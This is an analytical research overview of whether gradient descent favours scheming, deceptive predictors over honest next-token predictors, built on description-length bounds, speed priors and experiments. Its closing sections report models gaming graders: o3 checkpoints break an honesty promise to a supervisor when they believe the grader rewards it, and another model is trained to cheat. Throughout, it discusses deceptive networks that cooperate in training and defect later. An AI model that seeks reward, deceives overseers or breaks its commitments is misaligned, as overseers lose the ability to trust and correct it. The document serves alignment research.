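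A network trained on text is probably much closer to the other extreme. It needs concepts such as "newspaper" and "author" for millions of documents, and it can't rebuild them from physics every time because it has only a fixed number of layers per prediction. If the weights already store the concept of the training goal, the instrumental predictor omits only the bits that would mark this concept as the goal, and it needs other bits to mark "paperclips" instead.

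The reply is weaker still for next-token prediction, even if the weights store very little. Any network with a low loss already computes good probabilities for the next token at every step, so a predictor only has to connect them to its output. Training doesn't, however, force a network to compute human preferences in the same place on every token.

A deceptive program also needs time to work out the training goal. *The Speed + Simplicity Prior is probably anti-deceptive*, a post based on conversations with Hubinger, compares honest and deceptive models as short programs. The honest program stores a function that supplies a good stand-in for the training goal, which makes it faster but longer, though the difference in length may not be large. If training favours both short and fast programs, the result depends on how heavily it weighs running time against each bit of length.

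According to the post's admittedly vague intuition, storing a fact usually takes fewer resources than rediscovering it, because a search has to consider several other candidates. The post also suggests that developers start with very little computation per output and add more only until the network performs well. The deceptive program has to work out the honest program's task before solving it, so any time limit it can meet also gives the honest program enough time. For next-token prediction, the stored part could be as small as one connection, so it is hard to see what an instrumental predictor would gain by deriving it again.

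### Representing a concept and pointing at it

Carlsmith separates the bits needed to represent a concept from the bits needed to make it a goal once the network has it. Without this distinction, a goal can seem to need a long description just because its concept is complicated.

He limits the cost of representation with a rough calculation for a network of a trillion parameters. Suppose that at most 1% of them represent concepts as complex as honesty, and that the network has at least 10,000 such concepts. Each then takes at most about

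0.01 × 10¹² / 10⁴ = 10⁶ parameters.

If a schemer's goal took one parameter, leaving honesty out of the goal would save 999,999 parameters, or about a millionth of the network. Even this overstates the saving, because the schemer still has to understand honesty if training rewards it.

Carlsmith compares pleasure with wabi-sabi, a Japanese appreciation of imperfect and impermanent beauty, to separate the parameters needed to point at a concept from those needed to represent it. Wabi-sabi is plausibly the more complex concept, but it isn't obvious that a network with both concepts needs more parameters to pursue wabi-sabi than to pursue pleasure. Gradient descent may be able to reuse most of the parameters that already represent the concept, and an instruction such as "go for that" is equally short in both cases.

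This undermines simple arguments on both sides. Cross-entropy has a short formula and a paperclip is a simple object, but those facts concern what it takes to represent each one and don't show which has the shorter pointer.

### A numbered database

Pointers would differ in length if a network kept its concepts in something like a numbered database, with low numbers for the concepts that take the fewest parameters to store. In Carlsmith's example, pleasure takes 23 parameters and is number 15, while wabi-sabi takes 10,000 parameters and is number 125,355. In binary, 15 has 4 digits and 125,355 has 17, so the pointer to wabi-sabi is 13 bits longer. Carlsmith doesn't think real networks necessarily work this way. He also points out that somebody would still have to explain why concepts that are simple to store should be simple to look up.

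*How complex are myopic imitators*, a post written under Hubinger's guidance, orders the concepts by how often the network uses them. It assumes that the network implements a program about as short as possible, with a name for each function and concept. Such a program would give its shortest names to whatever it uses most, so that

bits needed to name x ≈ −log₂(uses of x / uses of all names).

A concept that accounts for one use in a thousand has a name about 10 bits long, and one that accounts for one use in a million has a name about 20 bits long.

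In the formula, the length of a name depends on how many places it appears in the program, not on how often the program runs those parts. A text predictor computes the next-token probabilities constantly, but they might appear only once in the program, where it produces its output, so their name may not be very short. The post then refines the formula by letting the length depend on context, because a good code uses few bits for a name that is expected at that point. In a program built up around predicting text, the next-token probabilities could well be expected at the output. The prediction goal would then take very few bits, though nobody has measured this in a real network.

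The training data may affect these lengths too. In the strongest version of this idea, doubling the number of examples that require a concept shortens its name by one bit. The post questions this version and also considers a weaker one, in which the new examples must use the concept in new ways. Under either version, a thousandfold increase in suitable examples would save about 10 bits. Carlsmith considers a similar possibility, that whatever matters during training becomes easier for a network to pursue. He notes that this would help the training goal and reward on the episode as well as schemers' goals.

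Writing about an algorithm could therefore shorten its description. Suppose an algorithm combines four names of 15 bits each, or 60 bits in total. If people discuss it online often enough for it to become one of the trillion most notable things, a network could refer to it directly in about 40 bits. Under a simplicity prior, saving 20 bits would make the algorithm about a million times more likely. The author worried that publishing descriptions of deceptive algorithms could make them more likely in this way, and moved the rest of the analysis to a separate document with an enciphered link so that simple web crawlers wouldn't collect it.

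In the analysis, algorithms that imitate without regard to consequences usually take fewer bits than their deceptive competitors. One of the two best imitators reuses a function the world model already needs for predicting how a particular person would respond in a given context. It sometimes loses because it can't exploit a flaw in the training score. The other predicts the contents of the training set and generalises terribly in some cases. These results favour predictors over schemers, but they concern a network fine-tuned for imitation after pre-training, and the author is "quite confident" that the assumptions don't hold for current deep learning systems.

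### A bound of 50 bits

Carlsmith limits the size of the difference without deciding how a network orders its concepts. Suppose the network has 2⁵⁰ concepts, or about 10¹⁵, that could become goals. A different 50-bit string can label each one, so an efficient code needs at most 50 bits for the average concept. If the simplest goal that scores well without scheming has a pointer of roughly average length, that pointer is at most 50 bits longer than the one for the simplest schemer's goal. At one parameter per bit, the difference is at most 50 parameters, or one twenty-billionth of a trillion-parameter network.

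The number of concepts is generous, at over a thousand per network parameter. With a million concepts, the same argument would give 20 bits.

Assuming an average pointer is less of a weakness than it looks, because a code can give some concepts short addresses without making the other addresses much longer. The first bit of every address can indicate whether a short address or a full 50-bit address follows. This adds one bit to every short address, and no concept takes more than 51 bits. A larger gap would therefore need an inefficient code or a goal that takes more than one pointer. Carlsmith expects the details of the argument to get tricky and doesn't try to work them out.

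The same 50 bits can look negligible or decisive, depending on the measure. In the table below, the results for the simplicity prior and the two-part code are illustrations, not estimates for a real network.

| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Share of capacity (Carlsmith) | 50 parameters out of 10¹² | One twenty-billionth |
| Literal simplicity prior (illustration) | 2⁵⁰ | Odds of about 10¹⁵ to 1 |
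| Two-part code (illustration) | 50 bits over 10¹³ tokens | Cancelled by an extra loss of 5 × 10⁻¹² bits per token |

If training favors shorter goals because they leave more parameters for other work, the right measure of the difference in length is its share of the network's capacity. Freeing fifty parameters out of a trillion would hardly improve a network's predictions.

Under a literal simplicity prior, the size of the shared world model doesn't affect the odds between the two networks. Its trillion parameters cancel, so the odds depend only on the remaining 50 bits and would be the same if the networks had a thousand parameters.

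The two-part code keeps those odds, but it also counts every bit of loss over the whole corpus. Giving six tokens a probability of 1/1,000 each, when the other network gives them 1/2, adds about 54 bits. If an instrumental predictor made this mistake on six tokens out of ten trillion, perhaps because its planning occasionally went wrong, it would lose the entire advantage of its shorter goal. A predictor could also make six such mistakes.

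Carlsmith concludes that schemers can probably have simpler goals than other networks, other things being equal, but that the differences may be quite small. Someone who applies a literal simplicity prior could accept his numbers and still think scheming overwhelmingly likely. That disagreement is about how much a difference in bits changes the odds that training produces one goal rather than another, so a more precise bit count wouldn't resolve it.

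### Many outcome goals to choose from

Carlsmith thinks the best simplicity argument for scheming is that training can use whichever suitable outcome goal has the shortest pointer, while a prediction goal has to point to prediction, wherever that is in the database. In his example, the training goal is number 12,634 and reward on the episode is number 35,364. If any goal that would motivate scheming is among the first 100, its pointer, measured by base-2 logarithms, is at least about 7 bits shorter than the training goal's and 8.5 bits shorter than reward's.

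As a toy calculation, suppose the database holds 2⁵⁰ concepts in random order and about one in a thousand, or 2⁴⁰, would work as an outcome goal. The first suitable concept is then likely to be around number 1,000, so specifying it takes 10 bits, while specifying a single target in a random position takes nearly 50. The gap of about 40 bits is the logarithm of the number of suitable goals.

But the prediction goal's position is unlikely to be random in a network trained to predict text. If its pointer takes 5 bits, no other goal can be more than 5 bits shorter, since no length is below zero. The same limit applies to all the outcome goals combined, because their weights add up to at most 1 by Kraft's inequality. The odds against a 5-bit prediction goal are therefore at most 32 to 1, however many outcome goals there are. In the earlier toy example, where the predictor with only an output rule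 took 20 bits, the limit is about a million to one.

Adding up the weights can make a big difference to the comparison. In the last set of toy prices, each outcome goal took 55 bits, 20 of which specified the object to maximise. If a world model has about a million objects and any of them would do, there are 2²⁰ such goals, and their total weight is

2²⁰ × 2⁻⁵⁵ = 2⁻³⁵.

This equals the weight of one 35-bit goal. The bits that specify the object don't count against the outcome goals as a group, because training doesn't favor one object over another. The group's effective length now equals that of the predictor that scores its outputs, which took 35 bits, but it is still 15 bits longer than the predictor with only an output rule.

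evhub compares only the simplest network of each kind, and says this approximates a simplicity prior pretty well. The approximation is good when one goal is much shorter than the rest. It misses 20 bits in this example, where a million goals have the same length.

A large total weight doesn't mean that any particular outcome goal is simple. Carlsmith gives the example of a murder in a town with a thousand equally likely suspects. "The murderer is a man" is more probable than "the murderer is a man with brown hair and a dog" because it covers more suspects. Similarly, training may have a good chance of producing some schemer even if each possible schemer has a longer description than the predictor.

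Training could also produce any of several prediction goals. If the four targets that "next token" could refer to have equally long descriptions, counting them together saves 2 bits. Each target can also extend to text unlike the corpus in many ways, and a full sum would have to include all of them. Counting one prediction goal against a million outcome goals is therefore misleading, although there are probably still more outcome goals.

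### Ten bits or ten thousand

A better world model makes both the prediction goal and other goals easier to specify, so progress in language models doesn't make the prediction goal safer unless it changes the difference between their description lengths. Suppose a weak network needs 300 bits for the prediction goal and 290 for an outcome goal, and a better network needs 30 and 20. Both descriptions are much shorter in the better network, but the difference is still 10 bits, so the odds still favor the outcome goal by 1,024 to 1.

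A better world model also contains more concepts, so the average address in the database gets longer. The description of an old goal needn't get much longer, though. If the new concepts don't help describe the goal, the code can include a short instruction to use the old numbering, which adds only a fixed number of bits.

An improvement would favour the prediction goal if it shortened that goal's description by more bits than it shortened the outcome goal's. This could happen if the network learned a lot about text prediction but little about its own effects on the world. An improvement would favour outcome goals if the network learned to compute the consequences of its own outputs, since those goals require this computation and a pre-trained network probably lacks it.

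The size of the difference also affects what developers could do about it. For example, evhub contrasts a gap of 10 bits with one of 10,000 bits.

If a literal simplicity prior held and the prediction goal were 10 bits longer than the goal about the world, about one training run in a thousand would produce a predictor. If it were 10,000 bits longer, the chance would be about one in 10³⁰¹⁰ per run, too small for any feasible number of runs to be likely to produce one.

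Pointers alone can't produce a gap of 10,000 bits. With Carlsmith's 2⁵⁰ concepts, even a goal that needed five full pointers would take only about 255 bits. A much larger gap would have to come from something the world model doesn't contain. For example, a network might have to store a long definition of human preferences, or a long list of decisions about how its data source extends to new cases. Next-token prediction needs no long definition, and training requires the list only if the corpus tests those cases. An instrumental predictor might need extra machinery for planning, but that would make its own description longer. So if prediction takes more bits to describe than a goal about the world, the gap is more likely to be tens of bits than thousands.

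Even a gap of 10 to 30 bits could be too large to overcome by repeating the training. A developer would need about a thousand runs to expect one predictor at 10 bits, and about a billion at 30 bits. The developer would also have to tell the predictor apart from the other networks, and couldn't do so from their behaviour in training.

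## Whether gradient descent favours goals with short descriptions

The 50-bit bound on the difference between two goals' description lengths is relevant to training only if training favours shorter descriptions. Gradient descent has no explicit rule that favours them. It changes the weights to reduce the loss, and developers often add a penalty for large weights, but neither the loss nor the penalty measures the length of a goal's description. Any bias towards short descriptions would have to arise indirectly, and people who expect one don't always mean the same thing by "simple".

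### Three meanings of "simple"

One meaning of "description length" is how long the algorithm that the weights implement would be if someone rewrote it in a language such as Python. evhub uses this meaning when he asks how much code it would take to write the algorithm down. Carlsmith notes that this assumes the network implements something more abstract than its own arithmetic. If the shortest faithful rewrite were a list of all the weights, no separate line of code would contain the goal.

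Carlsmith prefers to count the parameters that the network uses. This avoids having to choose a programming language, and parameters are a resource that gradient descent has to allocate. An algorithm that uses fewer parameters leaves more of them for other work, which he finds the most convincing reason for training to favour simplicity.

Other people call something simple when they only mean that it is probable. Carlsmith compares this to a gas in a box, where the molecules' being spread roughly evenly is "simpler" in the sense that it takes less work to achieve than gathering them in one corner. He suspects that some people who call schemers' goals simple mean that training can easily reach one or another of the whole set of such goals. That may be true, but it restates the claim that there are many such goals. Using this kind of simplicity as a reason to expect schemers would be circular,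 because "simple" here already means "probable".

A network's parameter count can be a poor guide to its program length. Abudy, Well and colleagues (2025) point out in *A Minimum Description Length Approach to Regularization in Neural Networks* that a network could in principle store an entire corpus in the digits of a single weight, which would make the program enormous. A short program can also need many parameters. "Repeat this step 50 times" is a short line of Python, but a standard transformer has separate weights in each layer, so 50 repetitions within one prediction could take 50 copies of the step. This matters for the instrumental predictor, which saves description length mainly by working out the training goal at run time. That reasoning takes little code in a language with loops but may take many parameters in a network without them.

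### How a change of language reverses the ranking

In the earlier toy example, where a reference took 20 bits, the predictor that scores its outputs took 35 bits and the paperclip goal took 55. Suppose a second language has a built-in 5-bit instruction, "choose the output that leads to the most of the following". The paperclip goal then takes 25 bits, while the predictor still takes 35. The odds are now about 1,000 to 1 in favour of paperclips, although neither network has changed.

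The predictor with only an output rule still has the shortest description in the second language, at 20 bits. But in a third language that had short names for objects in the world and none for quantities inside a network, referring to the next-token probabilities might take 60 bits.

The invariance theorem allows all of this. If a translator between two languages takes at most c bits in either direction, the length of each goal can change by up to c, and the difference between two goals can change by up to 2c. Carlsmith observes that discussions of complexity often ignore the constant, and he isn't sure when it matters. He also suspects that some people assume "simplicity realism", his term for the view that all measures of simplicity track one objective property. He grants that different measures often agree, but doesn't want to assume that simplicity realism is the reason.

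More data of the same kind can't correct a ranking of the two goals that came from the choice of language, because both goals already lead to the same predictions on the training data. So it doesn't help to argue, as is common, that the choice of language matters less as data accumulate. That argument relies on learners that start from different languages ending up making the same predictions.

The relevant language is therefore whatever real networks find easy to represent, and experiments can reveal something about that.

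### Simple functions in small networks

In *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025) studied networks that give a yes-or-no answer to seven binary inputs. The inputs have 128 possible combinations, so a string of 128 zeros and ones fully describes a network's behaviour, and there are about 3 × 10³⁸ possible strings. The team measured each string's complexity with a Lempel-Ziv method, which is related to file compression and counts the new patterns that appear when reading along the string. A string of alternating zeros and ones has low complexity, while a record of coin tosses has high complexity.

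Researchers gave a ten-layer network random weights 100 million times and recorded which function it computed each time. The probability of a function fell roughly as 2^(−K), where K is its complexity, so each extra bit of complexity roughly halved the probability, as in the standard simplicity prior. This bias towards simple functions was present before any training.

They then trained networks on 64 of the inputs and tested them on the other 64. About 2 × 10¹⁹ functions fit any such training set perfectly, and choosing among them at random would do no better than chance on the test. The trained networks did much better than chance when the target function was simple, but poorly when it was very complex.

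The exact strength of the preference for simple functions matters. The number of functions with complexity K grows as 2^K, so if each function's probability halves with each extra bit, every level of complexity has the same total probability. If the probability fell only as 2^(−0.8K), the functions at 100 bits would together be 2^(0.2 × 50), or 1,024, times as probable as those at 50 bits. Mingard and colleagues produced a weaker preference by starting the network from more widely scattered weights. The simplest functions were still about 10²⁵ times as probable as the average one, but the network generalised much worse, and training could not make up for the weaker preference.

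If the same kind of law applied to goals, the odds between two goals would depend as much on how quickly weight fell with description length as on the difference in bits. A 20-bit difference would give odds of about a million to one if each extra bit halved the weight, but only 4 to 1 if halving it took ten bits.

However, extending findings about these functions to goals is a large step. Mingard and colleagues found similar patterns in simple networks that classify handwritten digits and small photographs, using a different measure of complexity, but they didn't test language models. They think much of the recent progress in models such as GPT-4 probably comes from other biases, which the training algorithm introduces.

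They also identify a function by its outputs. A direct predictor and an instrumental predictor have the same outputs in training, so on those inputs they are the same function, and a preference among functions can't favour either. The two predictors differ only on inputs where the instrumental predictor would stop cooperating. A Lempel-Ziv measure would probably count that change in outputs as added complexity, because it is based on repeated patterns in the outputs and wouldn't detect that a short program containing an agent could produce them.

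The theory behind the experiments is also limited evidence that gradient descent favours goals with short descriptions. Under the Levin bound, the probability of drawing a function f with random weights is at most 2^(−K(f) + c), where c doesn't depend on f. Carlsmith had read a summary that made this look almost empty, because for any distribution over weights, one can design a code that gives the probable functions short names and so makes them "simple" automatically. He hadn't studied the result in depth, and he finds the experiments more substantive because they use practical measures of complexity. The bound also allows simple functions to be as improbable as complex ones, so the shortest goal needn't be a likely one.

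A network's apparent preference can also come from its training data. evhub gives the example of an image classifier that could learn either colour or shape and consistently learns colour. TurnTrout replied in a comment that networks rely on surface texture because developers train them on small random crops, which preserve texture but rarely a whole shape. With more natural crops, networks reliably learn shapes. evhub answered that the data and the network's biases are both essential. If so, a preference measured on one kind of data may not hold for another.

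### Training that starts from a perfect predictor

Abudy and colleagues tested whether training would keep a short, correct network if it started with one. They used six next-token prediction tasks in artificial languages, such as strings of matched brackets and a tiny fragment of English. Each task had a small "golden" network whose probabilities were exactly right. They measured the network's length by encoding its structure and its weights, with each weight written as a fraction. A weight of 1/10 has a shorter code than 0.02234, which becomes 1,117/50,000.

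In one experiment, an evolutionary search changed the networks at random and kept those with the best scores. The experiment compared the results of different scoring rules on matched brackets.

| What the search minimised | Network (bits) | Training data (bits) | Total (bits) | Test loss above the optimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss plus description length | 113 | 1,544 | 1,657 | 0.1% |
| Loss plus a penalty on the size of weights | 753 | 1,488 | 2,241 | 7.5% |
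| Loss plus a penalty on squared weights | 1,140 | 1,479 | 2,619 | 10.7% |
| Loss alone | 353 | 1,506 | 1,859 | 15.1% |

The golden network took 113 bits to describe, and only the search that counted description length kept it. The search that minimised loss alone added 240 bits to the network's description to save about 39 bits on the training data. The larger network fitted chance patterns in the sample, so it did worse on new strings.

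Abudy and colleagues then ran ordinary gradient descent from the golden weights on three of the tasks. With either penalty or none, the network moved away from the perfect solution and its test loss rose. They couldn't use gradient descent to minimise description length because it has no gradient to follow. *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning* (2025) proves that description-length objectives with strong theoretical guarantees exist for transformers, but notes that a gap remains between this theory and practical objectives for neural networks.

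These results are evidence against the idea that ordinary training penalises every bit of description length. However, they come from very small networks and small samples, and there is much less to gain from memorising chance patterns in a large corpus. Fractions may also be the wrong language for measuring description length. If every value near 0.02234 works equally well in a network, nothing about gradient descent makes that value more complex than 1/10.

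### A code based on the volume of weights

*Compressibility Measures Complexity* (Urdshals, Lau and colleagues, 2025) uses a code that takes this into account. The code draws on singular learning theory, a branch of statistics for models in which many parameter settings behave identically. A hypothesis gets a short code if a large share of all possible weight settings comes close to implementing it, so the architecture determines the description language. If one setting in 1,024 comes close, the code takes 10 bits.

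The share shrinks as one demands a closer match, at a rate that depends on a number λ, the learning coefficient. Each halving of the permitted error adds about λ bits to the code. If a model has two weights and both have to be right, λ is 1. If one of them can take any value without affecting the loss, λ is only 1/2. For n training examples, the leading term in the length of the description is

λ × log₂ n.

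A weight that has to be right adds 1/2 to λ, which comes to about 22 bits when n = 10¹³, while a weight that doesn't affect the loss adds nothing.

As an illustration, applying this measure to goals gives a different result from the toy bit counts. The object of an instrumental predictor's goal doesn't affect its score, so the weights that select the object could vary freely and would add almost nothing to the description length. But the weights that connect its planning to its predictions have to be right, or its loss rises. Three such weights that a direct predictor doesn't need would add about 65 bits, more than the 50-bit bound. On this measure, it hardly matters that paperclips are simple to describe, and the comparison depends on how much extra machinery the instrumental predictor needs. The measure can't decide a close comparison, because the full formula includes terms that don't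 grow with n and could easily exceed a few dozen bits.

Urdshals and colleagues tested the theory on Pythia, a family of open language models, at sizes up to 6.9 billion parameters. At many points in training, they rounded the weights to fewer and fewer permitted values until the loss rose by 0.5, and compared this limit with estimates of λ. The two were almost perfectly linearly related over a large part of training (R² = 0.98). Both increased during training, so the models became harder to compress.

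Carlsmith's worry about circular definitions applies to the code, which assigns short descriptions to large volumes by design. The agreement with rounding is more informative, because rounding is a separate test. But the code and rounding both measure a whole model. An allowance of 0.5 per token adds up to trillions of bits over a corpus of 10¹³ tokens, so a goal of a few dozen bits is far too small to detect this way. The estimates of λ are also sensitive to technical settings, and nobody knows the true values for large transformers.

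### Simple facts and simple goals

Even if gradient descent prefers simple functions, that preference might not carry over to goals. Gradient descent would probably fit a nearly straight row of dots with a straight line rather than an elaborate curve, and this usually helps because patterns in the world tend to be simple. Carlsmith points out that this explanation applies less readily to goals. Unless some form of moral realism is true, there are no "true goals" that a network could find by preferring simple ones. If gradient descent favoured simple goals anyway, it would be like a person who believes there are no moral facts but still prefers a simpler morality because simpler theories tend to be right about other things.

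This could still happen if the preference comes from the way weights produce behaviour. In the networks Mingard and colleagues studied, random weights tended to produce simple functions before the networks had seen any data, so the preference didn't come from the data. A similar preference might apply to anything that weights encode, including a goal, but the experiments measured it only for outputs.

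Carlsmith's objection affects the two kinds of predictor differently. A predictor with only an output rule consists of beliefs about text and a connection to the output, so a preference for simple beliefs applies to nearly all of it. An instrumental predictor also has a goal, which isn't a belief. If training favours only simple beliefs, it doesn't favour an instrumental predictor for having a short goal, and that predictor still needs weights for its additional reasoning.

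### The hydrogen test

Carlsmith's example of a network that maximises hydrogen can be used to test how strongly training selects for short goals. If training selects for them strongly enough to make scheming likely, and the path training takes doesn't matter, the network should end up with something close to the shortest long-term goal.

Suppose that the goal "gold coins over all time" takes 10 fewer bits to describe than the training goal, and "hydrogen over all time" takes 10 fewer bits than gold coins. Under the simplicity prior, the gold coin goal is 1,024 times as likely as the training goal, and the hydrogen goal is 1,024 times as likely as the gold coin goal. Someone who predicts scheming because of the first 10-bit difference should be just as confident, because of the second, that the schemer won't care about gold coins, even though the usual stories about schemers involve goals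 like that.

Humans don't fit the hydrogen prediction well, because evolution selected for reproductive fitness and people's goals are related to fitness in an understandable way. Carlsmith adds that this is weak evidence, since the outcome of evolution plausibly depended on the path it took.

People find "threat" a simpler concept than "hydrogen", presumably because threats mattered more to their ancestors. Training might likewise give a network shorter descriptions of the concepts it uses most. Hydrogen may therefore not be a simple concept for a network, but the same process would also shorten the description of the prediction goal.

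The other option is to accept that the path of training matters. Then a difference in bits no longer gives the odds, and we have to ask which goal gradient descent reaches first. Commenting on evhub's talk, Robert Kirk suggested that a network might adopt the training goal more easily early on, while its world model is still weak, because doing so requires less long-range planning and less understanding of its own situation. evhub considers the analysis that leaves out path effects the more robust of his two, since it doesn't require tracking the order in which a network learns things. He also says that simplicity and speed are only two of many biases in training, chosen because people understand them best.

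Carlsmith also reports Hubinger's answer to the objection that a network has little reason to protect a goal that training will keep shortening. Hubinger suggests that the network could reason about what kind of network training selects, and would cooperate because it might be the kind that best fits training's biases. Carlsmith doesn't see why a network would believe this if it can tell that its goal isn't yet as simple as possible.

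### The cost of reasoning from goal to task

The instrumental predictor has the disadvantage of needing more computation, because it has to reason from its own goal to the training task. evhub describes this as at least a couple of extra steps, and he thinks speed is the one respect in which deceptive networks clearly do worse.

How much they lose depends on how training limits computation. evhub notes that the limit is usually a fixed maximum, because the network's size determines how much it can compute. A transformer in pre-training runs all its layers on every token, so it saves no computation by finishing early. The extra steps matter only if they take up capacity that could have improved the predictions. The network might reduce the loss by doing this reasoning alongside the prediction, or by doing it once near the start of a text and reusing the result.

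If the extra steps did make predictions worse, even a tiny loss of accuracy would outweigh the bits saved by a shorter goal under the two-part code. Real gradient descent is too noisy to respond to such a small loss, but it may not respond to a 50-bit difference in the goals' description length either.

evhub also considers a bias towards low average computation, which would reward a network for finishing easy inputs quickly. Prompting a model to write out its reasoning might create such a bias if it favours the shortest reasoning that works. He expects that this would discourage deception on easy inputs, where it is unnecessary work, but not on inputs that need long reasoning anyway. He makes no claim that a network trained this way would generalise well.

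### What double descent shows about speed

evhub doubts that a preference for speed will prevent deception, because he thinks developers will avoid it. They build larger models so that the models can compute more, and with more computation a model can use an algorithm that is slower but has a shorter description. A strong preference for speed would make models less capable.

evhub's main evidence is double descent, in which a model's performance on new data first improves as the model grows, then gets worse, and then improves again. He shows a graph for language models trained on a translation task, where the error on new data is highest at about the size where the model can first fit its training data almost perfectly. He reasons that a strict preference for speed would select the smallest model that fits the data, which is the one that generalises worst. He concludes that patterns in the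 real world tend to have short descriptions but not fast computations.

However, the graph varies the model's size, not its running time. If "simple" means having few parameters, the smallest model that fits the data is also the simplest, and the graph seems to show that simple models generalise badly. evhub's reading works only if simplicity means program length, which the graph doesn't measure.

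He proposed a way to check this. He thought the peak appears because models become available in order of size, while gradient descent selects among those available partly by simplicity. If researchers could make models available in order of simplicity instead, the peak should disappear, and the first model to fit the data should generalise best. He also said experiments on double descent could change his view of these biases.

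More recent work gives some reason to doubt that the peak is related to speed. Mingard and colleagues note that double descent also occurs in kernel methods and Gaussian processes, which make predictions by comparing a new input with the training examples. These methods don't carry out long chains of reasoning, so an explanation of the peak needn't involve running time. In their own experiments, calculations for an infinitely wide network closely matched the results of training a much smaller one. They conclude that size isn't important to the basic question of why large networks generalise at all. This weakens the graph as evidence that a preference for speed would generalise poorly, though it doesn't show that such a preference would generalise well.

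Training may favour a direct predictor even without such a preference. evhub's argument is about a general bias towards fast algorithms, which would also penalise the slow computations that make predictions better. An instrumental predictor's extra steps don't improve its predictions, so when capacity is scarce, the training loss itself favours using those layers and weights for computations that do improve them.

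## What experiments on trained networks show about the price of a goal

Measuring the description length of a prediction goal directly would require two networks with the same world model but different goals, and a count of the bits by which their weights differ. Several experiments measure something close to this, but none counts the bits of a prediction goal.

### An objective that refers only to earlier tokens

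von Oswald, Schlegel and colleagues (2023), in *Uncovering mesa-optimization algorithms in Transformers*, trained small transformers to predict the next item in artificial sequences. Each item was a list of numbers. In the simplest task a hidden matrix turned each item into the next one, so the network had to estimate that matrix from the items it had seen so far. The textbook method is least squares, which picks the matrix Φ that minimises

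L(Φ) = Σₜ ½ ‖sₜ₊₁ − Φsₜ‖²,

where sₜ is the item at step t. If the items are single numbers and the sequence so far is 1, 2, 4, 8, the best Φ is (1×2 + 2×4 + 4×8) / (1² + 2² + 4²) = 42/21 = 2, and the prediction is 16.

The trained networks did something very similar while reading a sequence. A network with one simplified attention layer made almost exactly the same predictions as one step of gradient descent on L. Deeper networks, including standard transformers with seven attention layers, performed about as well as the same number of steps of a more elaborate method. Probes also decoded the next item more accurately from the activations of later layers, as one would expect if each layer improved the estimate.

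This is a learned objective that the network optimises internally and that refers only to neighbouring tokens in the context. Because it doesn't refer to a training set, a recorded loss or a grader, the weights need no bits to locate the training process, and the objective applies in deployment just as it does in training. But the network searches for a model of the sequence and then outputs whatever that model predicts. In the earlier terms, it is a predictor with only an output rule, because it uses the search to work out its expectations and doesn't choose outputs for their effects.

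The same work gives a rough size for such an algorithm. Von Oswald and colleagues could describe their deeper simplified networks almost without loss using 16 parameters per attention head in each layer, instead of 3,200. At 16 bits per parameter, that would be 256 bits instead of 51,200. These bits describe the whole prediction method, not just its objective, but they exclude the formula that uses the 16 numbers. The size also depends on the architecture. The team designed a new layer that solves the least-squares problem exactly in one step, whereas ordinary attention layers must be stacked and can only approximate the solution.

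One test showed how the objective extends to cases that training never covered. The team gave the trained networks a list of questions and answers, x₁, y₁, x₂, y₂ and so on, and asked for the last answer. Nothing in training had distinguished a question and its answer from any other two neighbouring items, so the networks had learned to treat every pair of neighbours as an example, including y₁ followed by x₂. This added n − 1 false examples to the n real ones. The error rose at first as the list got longer, and it never fell as far as it could have.

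All of this evidence comes from artificial data suited to least squares. Text has no hidden matrix, and a large language model may use many methods that no single objective covers.

### Behaviour that follows beliefs about the grader

A goal of scoring well does have to refer to the training process. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) looked for such goals in models trained by reinforcement learning, where an automated grader scores the outputs. When the grader rewards the intended behaviour, a model that aims for a high score behaves like one that aims for what its developers want, so the researchers changed what the models believed about the grader. They fine-tuned two copies of a model on separate sets of invented documents, which made opposite claims about what the grader rewards, and gave both copies the same task. They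 didn't put the claims in the prompt, because the model might have disbelieved them or recognised that it was being tested.

In one task, the model could finish only by breaking an explicit promise of honesty to a supervisor. The documents described either a grader that rewards finishing the task and a company leadership that prefers honesty, or the reverse. The models were two checkpoints (copies saved partway through training) of OpenAI's o3, from a run that trained capabilities but not safety.

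| Checkpoint | Broke the promise when the grader rewards finishing | Broke the promise when the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The gap grew from 16 percentage points to 78. Across 14 coding evaluations, the models also increasingly adopted whatever coding style they believed the grader preferred, such as double quotes. Their tendency to side with one non-grader party over another changed comparatively little. The trend was stronger in some evaluations than in others.

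This method can distinguish a written-in goal from a pointer because the invented documents should change the world model but not the goal. If the weights spelled out "finish the task", new beliefs about the grader would have little effect on behaviour, whereas a pointer to "what the grader rewards" would change behaviour as soon as the beliefs changed. The late checkpoint behaved much more like a network with a pointer. A long list of separate habits is a poor explanation, because the models followed preferences the researchers had made up. In a further test, training the open model gpt-oss-120b to cheat on its tasks increased its average shift towards the grader's preferences from 33 to 86 percentage points.

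evhub thought a reward signal was usually complex to specify, but the o3 results suggest that a reference to it is at least short enough for reinforcement learning to find in a model that already knows about graders. They don't give its length. They also don't show whether the model wants the score for its own sake, since Højmark and colleagues deliberately count a model as reward-seeking even if it pursues the score to protect some other goal. They treat reward-seeking as a property of a model on a certain kind of input, so a model could seek reward in coding tasks and not in ordinary conversation. And both checkpoints had already had some reinforcement learning, so the results say little about what pre-training alone produces.

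### A change of 208 bits

Another way to study how much information it takes to specify a goal is to measure how small a change to a trained network can alter its behaviour. Researchers often fine-tune a model by freezing its weights and training a small add-on called an adapter. *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* (Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2026) describes an adapter that can have as few as one trained parameter. It uses fixed random matrices to spread the trained parameters across all the network's layers. With 13 parameters trained by reinforcement learning on school maths problems, a version of Qwen2.5 with 7.6 billion weights solved 91% of the test problems.

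Each trained number takes 16 bits, so the adapter takes 13 × 16 = 208 bits. Anyone who has the original model and the adapter's code can rebuild the tuned model exactly. Therefore

K(tuned model | original model) ≤ 208 + c,

where c is the length of the code, including the seed for the random matrices. For comparison, a prompt of 13 tokens from a vocabulary of 65,536 also holds at most 208 bits.

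It's less clear how much those bits improved the score, because the paper gives the untrained model's score on these problems as 76% in one place and 88.2% in another. The improvement is easier to see on a set of six maths benchmarks, where the average rose from 40.3% to 50.1% after training 13 parameters and to 55.2% after training all the weights. The 40.3% and 55.2% figures come from another team's work, so the comparison isn't perfectly controlled.

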